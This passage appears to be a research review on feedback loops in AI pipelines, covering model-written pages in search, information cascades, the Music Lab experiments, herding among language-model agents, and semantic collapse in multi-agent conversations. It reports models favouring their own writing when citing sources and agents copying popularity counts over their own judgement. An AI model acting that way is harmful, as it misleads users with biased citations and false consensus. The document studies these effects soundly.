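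False pages appeared in search results much less often. When GPT-5 nano instead wrote articles with plausible but wrong names and numbers, these again made up 67% of the pages, but only 19% of BM25's top ten results and almost none of the results from a ranker built on GPT-5 nano. Accuracy with BM25 fell to 65.6%. Neither test fed answers back into the collection, so neither measures what would happen if the pipeline published its mistakes.

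### A model's preference for its own pages

Model-written text can gain an advantage after ranking as well as during it. In *RAG Collapse*, a paper from the marketing firm Graphite, Druck and Smith (2026) studied which pages a model uses after it receives them. They gave models real web pages on questions such as who the best Twitch streamers are, turned a model's answer into an article, placed the article among the sources and repeated the process.

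When one self-written article competed with the original pages, the model cited it 38.9% of the time. It cited other AI-generated pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4%. The self-written articles answered the question more directly, but among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap was still 38.2% to 13.3%. The model may prefer its own conclusions or its own style, and the results don't show which. Other AI-generated pages had almost no advantage over human-written ones, so the advantage seems specific to the model's own writing.

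Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended with essentially one answer. In nine repeats of the Twitch question, different streamers survived each time, as expected under lock-in. But two of the three designs eventually removed every original page, leaving no original material to counter the convergence. The third kept the originals searchable, and 74% to 83% of its simulations still converged, depending on the model and type of question. None of the designs added new human-written pages, and Druck and Smith don't claim to have shown that this convergence is already happening on the web.

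### What the live web looks like

*Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026), a study for Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, examined Google's top ten results from June 2026. Pages whose text was at least 80% AI-generated made up 8.4% of first-place results and 11.7% of tenth-place results. If Google strongly favoured model-written text, their share should be higher in first place than in tenth. But the pages also differed in content, and Law suspects that AI-generated pages are usually worse, so a penalty for poor content could outweigh a preference for model style.

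The amount of model-written text a search can find also depends on the age of the subject. According to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 10% of English-language pages in a July 2026 sample showed signs of AI authorship, but over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release did. A search about a new product will therefore probably return more model-written text than a search about the Roman Empire.

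Estimates of how often AI systems cite such pages vary widely. Druck and Smith asked ChatGPT questions, most of which compared products, businesses or people. A detector classed 42.7% of its sources as at least partly AI-generated in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January. Allaham and Diakopoulos audited four systems and put the share across them at about 16% of citations on health, 13% on the environment and 11% on politics. The two studies used different questions and detectors, so neither gives a general rate.

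Some evidence suggests that AI systems also favour model-written text when choosing what to cite. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Kakimov and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after controlling for search rank. But *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that when the prompt names each source's author, models can favour sources labelled as human.

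### Five pages, one test

Suppose the shop's agent searches the web to find out whether a new database driver causes checkout timeouts. The top five pages all say it does. The oldest is a blog post by an engineer who tested the driver. A model summarised the post for a technology site, another model rewrote the summary, and two buying guides drew on both the summary and the rewrite.

Assume that the driver is equally likely to be faulty or harmless before the search, and that a test gets the answer right 80% of the time. One test reporting a fault then makes a fault four times as likely as not. If the author of each later page copies the claim with probability $c$ and otherwise runs a new test, the odds after reading five agreeing pages are

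$$4 \times \left(\frac{c + 0.8(1-c)}{c + 0.2(1-c)}\right)^{4}$$

| How often later pages copy | Odds that the driver is faulty | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Half the time | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Nine times in ten | 5 to 1 | 84% |
| Always | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If all four later pages are copies, the five pages count as one piece of evidence, as Kohli's formula for panels of judges also implies. The chance that all five are wrong is then one in five, compared with about one in 3,000 for five separate tests.

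The mistake matters most when new evidence conflicts with the earlier pages. Suppose a sixth page reports a new test in which the driver worked perfectly. The two tests now have opposite results, so the odds of a fault should return to even. An agent that treats all six pages as independent would still put those odds at 256 to 1, and an agent that reads only the top five pages might never see the sixth.

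None of this requires source bias or a false claim. If the blog post is correct, its copies are too, but they add no evidence. Yu and colleagues' articles likewise added 20 pages per question but no source beyond the original ten.

Copies can also be hard to recognise. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI rewrites of news articles rarely added substantial new facts but made the collection look more varied in a comparison of the texts' vectors. A filter that removes near-identical pages could therefore keep all five pages about the driver. If the engineer later finds a mistake in the test and corrects the blog post, the other four will still contain the original claim, and an agent that counts pages will treat the correction as the outlier.

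## Popularity feedback in recommender systems and groups of AI agents

The buying guides that blamed the database driver added no evidence, because their authors copied the claim without testing it. A group can also waste evidence that its members have. In an information cascade, people sensibly follow earlier choices, so their own choices stop revealing what they know. *Sequential Naive Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and Mueller-Frank, 2021) builds on the standard model of this behaviour, from 1992 papers by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

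### A cascade among engineers

Suppose engineers at many companies choose in turn between two database drivers, A and B. One driver is faulty, and before any testing, each is equally likely to be the faulty one. Each engineer runs a private test that correctly identifies the good driver 70% of the time. Engineers can see earlier engineers' choices but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an engineer follows their own test.

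The first engineer follows the test and, say, chooses A. The second infers that the first test favoured A. If the second test favours B, the evidence balances and the second engineer chooses B, so a second choice of A reveals a second test in A's favour. Now suppose the third engineer's test favours B. The odds that A is the sound driver are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{2}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=\frac{7}{3}$$

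or 70%. The third engineer should choose A despite the test, and would have chosen A anyway if the test had agreed. The choice therefore reveals nothing, and the fourth engineer faces the same decision as the third. Everyone chooses A from then on.

On average, the herd forms after three or four choices. It settles on the faulty driver with probability $0.3^2/(0.7^2+0.3^2)$, or 16%. If the engineers had published their test results instead, the majority of 25 results would have been right 98% of the time.

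Such a herd is easier to break up than its size suggests, because even a thousand choices of A contain only the information from two tests. If someone publishes a test that is right 90% of the time and it favours B, the odds on A drop to 0.6 to 1, and engineers go back to using their own results. But this only happens if they know that most earlier engineers were following the herd. An engineer who treats every choice as a separate test would put the odds on A at about 23 million to one after seeing 20 choices of A. Arieli and colleagues prove that a group that reasons this way can't be relied on to reach the truth, whatever rule its members use to turn beliefs into choices.

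They also found a simple rule that does work for people who see only the totals. Each engineer uses a driver's share of earlier choices as the starting probability that it is the right one, updates that probability with the private test, and picks that driver with a probability equal to the result. An engineer who is 60% sure of A picks A 60% of the time. If 10% of earlier choices were right, the next has a 15.8% chance of being right, and if half were right, it has a 58% chance. From any mixed start, this chance exceeds the current share, so the share of right choices approaches 100%.

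Each engineer would be right more often by always picking the driver more likely to be correct. But if everyone did this, then once fewer than 30% of earlier choices were right, even a correct test result couldn't outweigh them, and every later engineer would choose wrongly. The random choices make individual engineers somewhat less accurate, but they allow private evidence to keep reaching later engineers.

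### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts used replicate runs to test how much listeners follow one another's choices (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them, and could then download them.

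Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate worlds, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. A song's share of downloads among participants who saw no counts measured its appeal.

Showing the counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds, and it also made success less predictable. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between pairs of worlds. If a song took 1%, 3% and 8% of downloads in three worlds, the differences would be 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, for an average of 4.7. Averaged over all songs, unpredictability was higher between worlds with counts than between random halves of the world without them. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never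 did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

The songs, the starting counts and the kind of participant were the same in every world, so early downloads must have affected later ones.

In the first experiment, the site showed songs in a grid in random order. In the second, it listed them in one column by number of downloads, and both inequality and unpredictability rose. This could be because the counts were easier to compare or because people click on whatever is at the top. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later studies that tried to separate these explanations. Hogg and Lerman estimated that position had twice the effect of social influence, and Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking affected unpredictability more than social influence did. A version run in a supervised computer room showed no effect of social influence.

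### Why a false lead often fades

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether false popularity also reinforces itself. They reversed the songs' true popularity ranking and showed the false counts to some of the site's 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but songs with high appeal eventually regained their popularity.

Van de Rijt, in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that such recovery is the usual outcome. He reanalysed experiments in which people saw information that heavily favoured a worse option, and the better option gained ground in each one. He also ran a new experiment, long enough for the shares to settle, in which people chose between two options, such as two works of art, on seven questions of taste. In one version, about 3,500 people answered each question. The less attractive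 option began with a false lead of roughly 110 choices to 10, but it lost its majority on every question.

A false lead of 100 choices is small beside 3,500 real ones, so it lasts only if it changes how people choose. In urn terms, an option's share can fall even if people pick it more often as its share rises, because they may still pick it less often than that share. If 92% of the displayed choices favour a painting but only 45% of new visitors choose it, its share falls, even though the display led some of them to choose it.

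Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, asked what kind of influence would be enough to keep the worse option ahead. They found that people often respond to which option leads more than to the size of the lead. Let $x$ be the worse option's share of past choices. They split the chance that the next person chooses it into a smooth part and a jump at one half:

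$$f(x)=g(x)+\frac{M}{2}\,u(x)$$

where $u(x)$ is $+1$ when the option leads and $-1$ when it trails, so $M$ is the size of the jump. The option's disadvantage when the two are equally popular is $d = 1-2g(\tfrac12)$. Just above one half, the formula gives

$$f = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{M-d}{2}$$

If $M$ exceeds $d$, an option with a tiny lead attracts more than half of the next choices, and the lead can last. Suppose 45% of people choose the worse option when the two are tied, so $d$ is 0.10. With a jump of 0.20 and no other influence, 55% choose the worse option when it leads and 35% when it trails, and its share can settle at either figure. With a jump of 0.06, only 48% choose it when it leads, so it soon loses the lead.

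The condition also reproduces a threshold from the urn models. For an agent that follows the majority of its whole memory with probability $w$, and otherwise makes a check that is right 80% of the time, the jump is $w$ and the disadvantage of wrong notes is $0.6(1-w)$. The jump is larger than the disadvantage when $w$ exceeds 0.375, the same value at which the lasting wrong majority first appeared.

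Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on 57 questions from three experiments. The worse option finished ahead in at least one trial for 27 of the 28 questions where $M$ exceeded $d$, and for five of the 29 where it didn't. "Worse" means less popular among people who saw no counts, even on trivia questions, where that option was sometimes correct. Some of the majorities might also have disappeared in longer trials. Still, the result explains why the experiments disagreed. In van de Rijt's experiment, the questions with large jumps happened to be the ones where one option was much more attractive. In an experiment on political opinions, participants learned only which party's supporters agreed more with a statement, and the early leader could stay ahead on 19 of 20 statements.

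That experiment suggests that a "most popular" label helps the leader as much at 51% as at 95%, so the leader keeps its full advantage while the challenger catches up. Displaying counts instead would give the leader less of an advantage as the gap closes.

### Lists in order of popularity

When a recommender system sorts items by popularity, one more click can make an item jump from second place to first. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) analyses the extreme case in which users choose purely by position. In that case, the order of the list eventually stops changing, and every final order is equally likely.

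Suppose two identical items are ranked by clicks, and the top one gets 60% of new clicks because of its position. Its lead then grows by an average of one click for every five made. If it leads by $k$ clicks, the chance that the other item ever catches up is $(0.4/0.6)^k$, which is 13% for a lead of five and 1.7% for a lead of ten. Chance in the early clicks therefore determines which item ends up with 60% of the clicks and which with 40%.

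The arbitrary order lasts only if users don't strongly prefer the second item. If they do, the first may get only 46% of clicks even at the top, and it will lose its place. A moderate preference isn't enough to displace it. If the less attractive item gets 52% of clicks at the top and 32% below, either item can stay in front.

*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) models a market like Music Lab, where people try an item before deciding whether to take it. If the site ranks items by quality and still shows their popularity, the market becomes predictable, and social influence turns the best items into blockbusters because the popularity counts amplify whatever the ranking promotes. To rank this way, the site needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from those counts, such as the choices of people who never saw them.

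Feedback between people and a model can also have a tipping point. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that update their beliefs partly from each other. With $N$ agents and degrees of trust $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the two directions, the critical point is $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$. When this product was 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. When it was 1.1, they settled on a false value in all 15 simulations. With 101 agents and equal trust in both directions, trust of only 0.1 is enough to reach the critical point. The agents give too much weight to beliefs they helped to form, as if they were independent evidence.

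### Music Lab with language models

Agents can take the place of both the recommender and its users. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier studies of recommender feedback. Chaney and colleagues (2018) found that it made people's choices more alike and less useful to them, and Mansoury and colleagues (2020) found that it amplified existing popularity bias. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues then repeated the Music Lab experiment with 168,480 agents built on 13 models.

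The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned about their reputation in training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. The agent looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

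Each model had its own 17 worlds, in which every agent used that model. In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw the counts beside titles in random order. In eight worlds with strong influence, agents saw the counts beside titles sorted by count, and were told about the sorting in the prompt.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each world moved from independent judgement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

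$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i\,\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of recommendations in the world with counts, and $q_i$ is its share in the independent world. If all the songs were equally appealing and all the recommendations were spread evenly over half of them, $D$ would be 0.69. If they were spread evenly over a quarter of the songs, it would be 1.39. $D$ averaged 1.19 across the 13 models under strong influence.

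Every model diverged from its independent judgements under both weak and strong influence. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as humans did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. The eight models that answered without extended reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as humans did.

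Parallel worlds also ended up with different hits. For the models without reasoning, a song's share differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points between two worlds with strong influence, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1%. About 70% of the recommendations in one world would have to move to different songs to match the other world's results. Between random halves of the independent world, only about 7% would have to move, so these models had quite stable preferences when they couldn't see the counts.

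### What the first 30 agents decided

The researchers then compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each world with those of all later agents. The table shows correlations between songs' market shares. The middle columns compare a world that had counts with the independent world, and the last two compare the first 30 agents with the later agents in the same world.

| Population | Match with independent choices, weak | Same, strong | First 30 match later agents, weak | Same, strong |
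|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

When influence was strong, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did in all 13 models. When influence was weak, this was true in 12 of the 13. For humans, early choices were the better predictor only when the list was sorted by popularity.

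A high correlation in the last columns doesn't prove influence by itself, because early and late agents that like the same songs will agree without seeing each other's choices. Shared taste could explain much of GPT-5's figures, but not Gemma's. Gemma's later agents reproduced the early ranking almost perfectly, and that ranking had little to do with what the same model chose when it saw no counts.

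The two-step task helps an early lead grow. The counts affect which titles an agent opens and then how it judges the lyrics, and a song that no agent opens can't be recommended. When agents could open 12 songs instead of four, divergence under strong influence fell for every model, from 1.19 to 0.75 on average. The differences between worlds shrank by only about a sixth.

Divergence rose in seven of the eight models tested when the temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes output less random, though the average rose only from 1.62 to 1.75. This fits the engineers' case, where always picking the more likely option made wrong herds easier to sustain.

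More capable models were less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues found a rank correlation between general intelligence index scores and divergence of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. Capability and reasoning mostly went together in this sample, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Models stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest-scoring model tested, may follow the counts less on a task this simple. The researchers also expect this, but they warn that harder tasks, and agents that argue with or pressure each other, could raise susceptibility again.

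### Recovery in human and model worlds

Hashemi and colleagues looked for self-correction with a method that van de Rijt had applied to Music Lab. They split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and checked which half agreed better with the songs' appeal. In 15 of 16 human worlds, the later half agreed better. The rank correlation in the human worlds rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when influence was weak and from 0.58 to 0.66 when it was strong. Among the model worlds, agreement rose in some and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

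For a model like GPT-5, whose choices already matched appeal well, a small change may just mean that there was little to correct. That explanation doesn't apply to the models whose hits were almost unrelated to appeal. A 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu, which Hashemi and colleagues cite, suggests one possible reason these models didn't recover. It found that wrong answers from peers worsened models' answers more than right ones improved them.

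It is unclear whether the model worlds were locked in. They started alike and ended up very different, as lock-in requires. But the runs stopped after 720 agents, and differences between worlds generally levelled off or narrowed as recommendations accumulated. Hashemi and colleagues say that correction might still occur in longer runs.

They also treat the comparison with humans as a rough benchmark because the experiments differed. People listened to recordings, sampled as many songs as they liked and chose whether to download them. The agents read lyrics, opened exactly four songs each and decided whether to recommend them. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and agents saw them in a list. Only a human experiment with the same songs and task could show how much of the gap comes from the models.

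In a randomly ordered list, people strongly favoured songs near the top, while most of the models chose almost evenly across all 48 positions. When the list was ordered by popularity, people were therefore probably responding partly to position, so the comparison understates how much more popularity influenced the models than people.

### Agents that return to busy claims

Popularity can also shape how a group of agents divides its work. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. All the agents in a group used the same model. They produced claims, meaning intermediate results that other agents could revise, contradict, merge or split into further tasks.

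If claim $i$ has already attracted $x_i$ such actions, Venkatesh and Cui model the chance that an agent works on it next as

$$P(i)=\frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}}$$

This is the power-rule urn with many colours and $\beta$ in place of $q$. At $\beta = 0$, agents pick claims at random. In the records, claims with more past activity attracted more new work than they would have under random choice, and the effect grew with group size. In large groups, the busiest tenth of active agents did roughly 34% of the work.

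Agents opened new lines of work far more often than they merged them. In small groups and short chains of work, they made 21 merges for every 100 actions that expanded the work, compared with seven in the largest chains among 512 agents. Moderately active runs succeeded most often, and 68% of the most active runs failed.

None of this proves that early attention caused the group to keep working on a claim. An important claim deserves more work whenever it appears, and a hard task produces both more disputes and more failures. A positive $\beta$ is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because in the urn one colour takes over only when the exponent exceeds 1. To test for early advantage, an experimenter could start from the same set of claims, add early activity to a few chosen at random, and see whether the group still favoured them much later.

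Venkatesh and Cui tested a remedy for the shortage of merging. When a chain of work had expanded much more than it had merged, their program paused expansion and sent agents to combine the existing branches. Success rates rose by 2% to 12% relative to their previous level, with the largest gains in planning tasks where agents could communicate freely. This is good evidence that too little merging was hurting the groups, but it doesn't show whether the agents had become attached to the wrong claims.

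### From a crowd to one agent's memory

Limited attention affects an agent's memory in much the same way as a music chart. If a memory system ranks notes by past use and the agent reads only the top three, the agent can't find out whether the fourth is useful. A small difference in past use then determines whether a note has any influence. Copilot's memories have a mild version of this feedback, since agents renew the ones they find useful and the rest expire. A search based only on similarity doesn't directly favor notes for past use, but if an agent writes the same conclusion into several notes, those notes can still fill the top three places.

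Such a memory has no close equivalent to listeners' private tastes. Each new person at Music Lab brought a fresh opinion, and even a person swayed by the counts added some information about the songs. These opinions pulled the songs' popularity in the human worlds back towards their appeal. An agent that works alone uses the same model for every task and often starts with the same check. The invented listeners in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment are an intermediate case, because their prompts differed but each world still ran on one model. A memory can therefore hold hundreds of notes but very few independent observations, so its owner shouldn't count on the recovery seen among human listeners.

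Songs also have no correct ranking. Their appeal in these experiments is defined by what a group chooses when its members can't see each other's choices. An agent recommending songs to other people might reasonably consider what others have recommended, so departing from those independent choices isn't necessarily a mistake.

A checkout fault has a cause that the right measurement can reveal, so $d$ in the marginal-majority formula represents how strongly a fresh check favours the correct diagnosis when the notes are evenly split. If the shop's agent looks at the server's memory graph, $d$ is large and a majority of wrong notes is hard to sustain. If it looks only at the query log, which fits both diagnoses, $d$ is close to zero, and even a slight tendency to side with the majority can keep the wrong diagnosis ahead.

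## How variety is lost within and between runs

In the Music Lab experiments, when listeners could see download counts, each separate group of listeners concentrated its downloads on fewer songs, but the groups differed more from one another. So variety within a run (the number of distinct ideas in it) can fall while variety between runs (how much replicate runs differ) rises. In an AI pipeline, either kind of variety can fall without the other.

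### Counting answers

If a share $p_i$ of the answers are of kind $i$, the entropy and the effective number of answers are

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

The effective number of answers is how many equally common answers would have the same entropy as the actual answers. It is 1 if every answer is the same and 10 if ten answers are equally common. If one answer makes up 80% and another 20%, it is 1.65.

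Suppose the shop's agent handles the same series of tickets in ten replicate runs of equal length. The table gives the effective number of diagnoses within a run and across all ten runs pooled. Dividing the pooled number by the within-run number gives the variety between runs.

| What the ten runs do | Within a run | Pooled | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each settles on a different diagnosis | 1 | 10 | 10 |
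| All settle on the same diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each spreads its tickets evenly over the same ten diagnoses | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The first two rows look the same in a single run, and pooling the answers hides the difference between the first and third.

The effective number also doesn't show how the answers are distributed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that many models' metaphors about time fell into two main clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 new responses from 15 models. Among the 617 that offered just one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest were scattered over several other images. The effective number for these responses was 1.86, which could be misread as two common choices.

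Longer texts rarely fall into clear categories, so researchers often turn them into vectors and measure the angle between them. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles, and similarity is 1 minus the distance. These measures need a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, the level *Artificial Hivemind* had treated as convergence.

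### When another run helps

A small change to Pólya's urn shows why runs may end up different or alike. Let $x$ be the share of notes in memory that favour the red diagnosis, and let $m$ be how often the model would choose red with an empty memory. If the model gives its own preference a weight $w$ and otherwise copies a random note, then

$$f(x) = (1-w)\,x + w\,m$$

With $w = 0$ this is Pólya's urn, and each run settles at its own random share. With any larger $w$ the only equilibrium is $m$, so every run moves toward it whatever its first notes contained. If $w$ is 0.5, a hundredfold growth in memory closes nine tenths of the gap between a run's share and $m$. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) builds on a related theorem about chains of ideal learners, each learning from the previous one's output. In such a chain, the starting point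 eventually stops affecting the results, and the hypotheses come to follow the learners' prior, which is what they would have believed without any data.

If each run's diagnosis is independently random and has a 30% chance of being right, ten runs will include at least one right diagnosis 97% of the time. If the runs all follow the same fixed preference instead, and it is right for 30% of faults, ten runs are no better than one. In the first case, somebody still has to recognise the right diagnosis, but when the runs disagree, the operator can see from their disagreement that the diagnosis is uncertain.

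Separate runs helped a lot on one task in *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), where models searched a hidden tree of rewards in which some branches looked good early but led nowhere. In a single run of 48 steps, GPT-5 found 63% of the best possible reward on average. When the researchers split the same budget into four runs of 12 steps and kept the best result, it found 94%. A single long run could have made all the same queries, so the gain came from starting afresh instead of continuing down a bad branch. On a logic task, the split made little difference, at 76% compared with 78%. In both tasks the environment scored every attempt, which made it easy to pick the best run.

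*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) shows how strong a shared preference can be. The study used bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs are unknown at first. The three options paid 75, 50 and 25 points, and in one condition the best was labelled "Lowest" and the worst "Highest". Regret is scored as 0 for always choosing the best option and 1 for always choosing the worst.

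When OLMo-3.1-32B recommended clothing under these misleading labels, its average regret over ten runs was 1.00. To the precision reported, that means every run chose the worst option almost every time, so another run would not have helped. Its regret was 0.47 with random strings as labels and 0.00 with accurate labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret with the misleading labels was only 0.22. The models also explored more when the rewards were negative numbers, which suggests that a positive score was enough to stop the search.

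Switching to a different model may restore more variety than running the same one again. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models.

### Conversations with nothing coming in

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of the same model take turns talking for 1,000 rounds, with fixed weights, no outside information and no assigned topic or goal. Each copy read the recent conversation and retrieved older parts from memory. The researchers ran three such conversations for each of five models.

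The researchers converted each block of ten rounds into a vector and defined "within-run diversity" as a block's distance from the conversation's first ten rounds. This distance rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, while the models kept using new words. The distance doesn't measure how many ideas a conversation covers, because a conversation that moved once to a distant subject and stayed there could score the same as one that visited a hundred subjects equally far from the opening.

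Two other measures more closely reflect variety within a run. The first is the effective number of topics in each ten-round stretch, based on a statistical topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. This number fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, and the leading topic's share rose from 71% to 84%. Neighbouring stretches also became more alike, so the conversations were not just moving through many topics one at a time. The second measure, the Vendi score, is the effective number of different texts in a set, counting similar texts as partly the same. It fell much less. For sets of ten short snippets, it went from 7.2 in the first third of a conversation to 7.0 in the last.

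Kong and colleagues compared model conversations with human Reddit threads of the same length, using the same six questions to start both. Out of 20 passages, the effective number of different passages was 11.2 for the human threads and 5.0 for the models. Between the early and late parts, this number fell by about 0.3 for the models and rose by about 0.5 for people. Most of the gap was therefore present early on, and gradual narrowing explains little of it. The human threads had more contributors, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for that. Each new commenter also brought outside experience, which the closed groups of models lacked by design.

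Kong and colleagues describe variety between runs as persistently low, but this is harder to judge because the human baseline from Reddit covers only variety within a run. When they clustered the ten-round stretches, the clusters matched individual runs better than stages of the conversation. Each run therefore remained somewhat distinct, although the clusters were close together.

Choosing words more randomly did not reliably add variety within or between runs. With Phi-4, the average distance between runs was 0.45 at temperature zero and 0.02 at temperature 2, where the text often broke down into nonsense. Runs at temperature zero could still differ because the agents had different names and identifiers in each run, and the conversation could build on that small difference.

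In another of the study's controls, a single model that read only its own output showed the same early movement and slowing, so the effect doesn't require a group. Two evaluator models judged which passages were similar from the texts alone, and their judgments largely matched the vector distances. None of the 13 changes that Kong and colleagues made to the set-up reliably restored coherent variety, but most of these tests had only three runs per model and condition, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

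Kong and colleagues propose a mechanism in which common words and ideas in the context become more likely while rare ones disappear. In their transcripts, nearly all the words that were common early survived, but rare ones often didn't. This is weak evidence of feedback, because a rare word is less likely to turn up in any later passage even if nothing has changed. They also found more direct evidence inside one small model, where parts of the network that copy earlier sequences became somewhat more active as the conversation went on.

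### Where debates end

Ko and Geiping (2026) asked in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* whether a model's conversations end up similar even when they start from different topics. They had two agents debate for 20 turns, one in favour and one against, across 7 models and 20 controversial topics. The two agents were the same model in some debates and different models in others.

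The researchers subtracted the topic's average vector from each reply's vector, which leaves mainly differences in style and approach. Debates between copies of one model began close to those of other models, then moved towards a region typical of that model. Runs of the same model therefore had similar endings. The experiment measured only variety between runs, not the number of ideas within a debate.

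The numerical evidence for separate regions is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endings. They took a result above 1 as a sign of separation. But if $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two models' spreads and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the centres of their endings, the score is

$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

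This score is above 1 for any two models whose endings vary. Two models with identical sets of endings would each score 2. The reported scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and four were below 2. A low score doesn't disprove separation, since it can also mean the neighbour's endings are tightly grouped.

The controls are more convincing. The regions remained when both agents had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds. The models also had recognisable habits, such as Claude Haiku's commenting on the conversation itself, for which it scored 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the next model scored 0.12. In Kong and colleagues' much longer conversations, a classifier could still tell which model had written the text after 1,000 rounds. Each model's own preferences explain both results better than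 early accidents do.

When different models debated each other, their endings were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. The effect ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly negative for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. A pipeline that puts several models into one conversation may therefore lose some of the variety it would get by running them separately. Positions on the topic followed no single pattern, as some models softened their assigned view while Grok held a strong one throughout.

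### People in the loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues, extends the argument to people who use chatbots. Developers train a model on what people write, the model influences what people believe, and later models are trained on what people write next. Unlike the pipelines with fixed weights, this loop includes retraining.

In the formal model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity and share their beliefs through an AI system. The critical product $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, which combines group size and trust, is the total confidence that comes back to the group from one unit of a person's confidence. If it is 1.1, the returned confidence grows by 10% on each round trip and is 117 times as large after 50, while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. The earliest measurement errors then permanently dominate the group's beliefs. In this model, variety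 is lost within each group because everyone ends up agreeing, but separate groups would settle on different false values because their early errors were different.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. A hundred agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions taken from a Reddit forum and consulted an authority, built on the same model, that saw and summarised all their opinions. On each of four topics, the opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. Convergence is unsurprising, since the prompts presented the authority as an expert and the agents received no new evidence. Which extreme they reached could reflect chance events early in the run or GPT-4.1 Nano's leaning. Chance would be the better explanation if repeated runs on one topic ended at different extremes, and the model's leaning would be more likely if they always ended at the same one.

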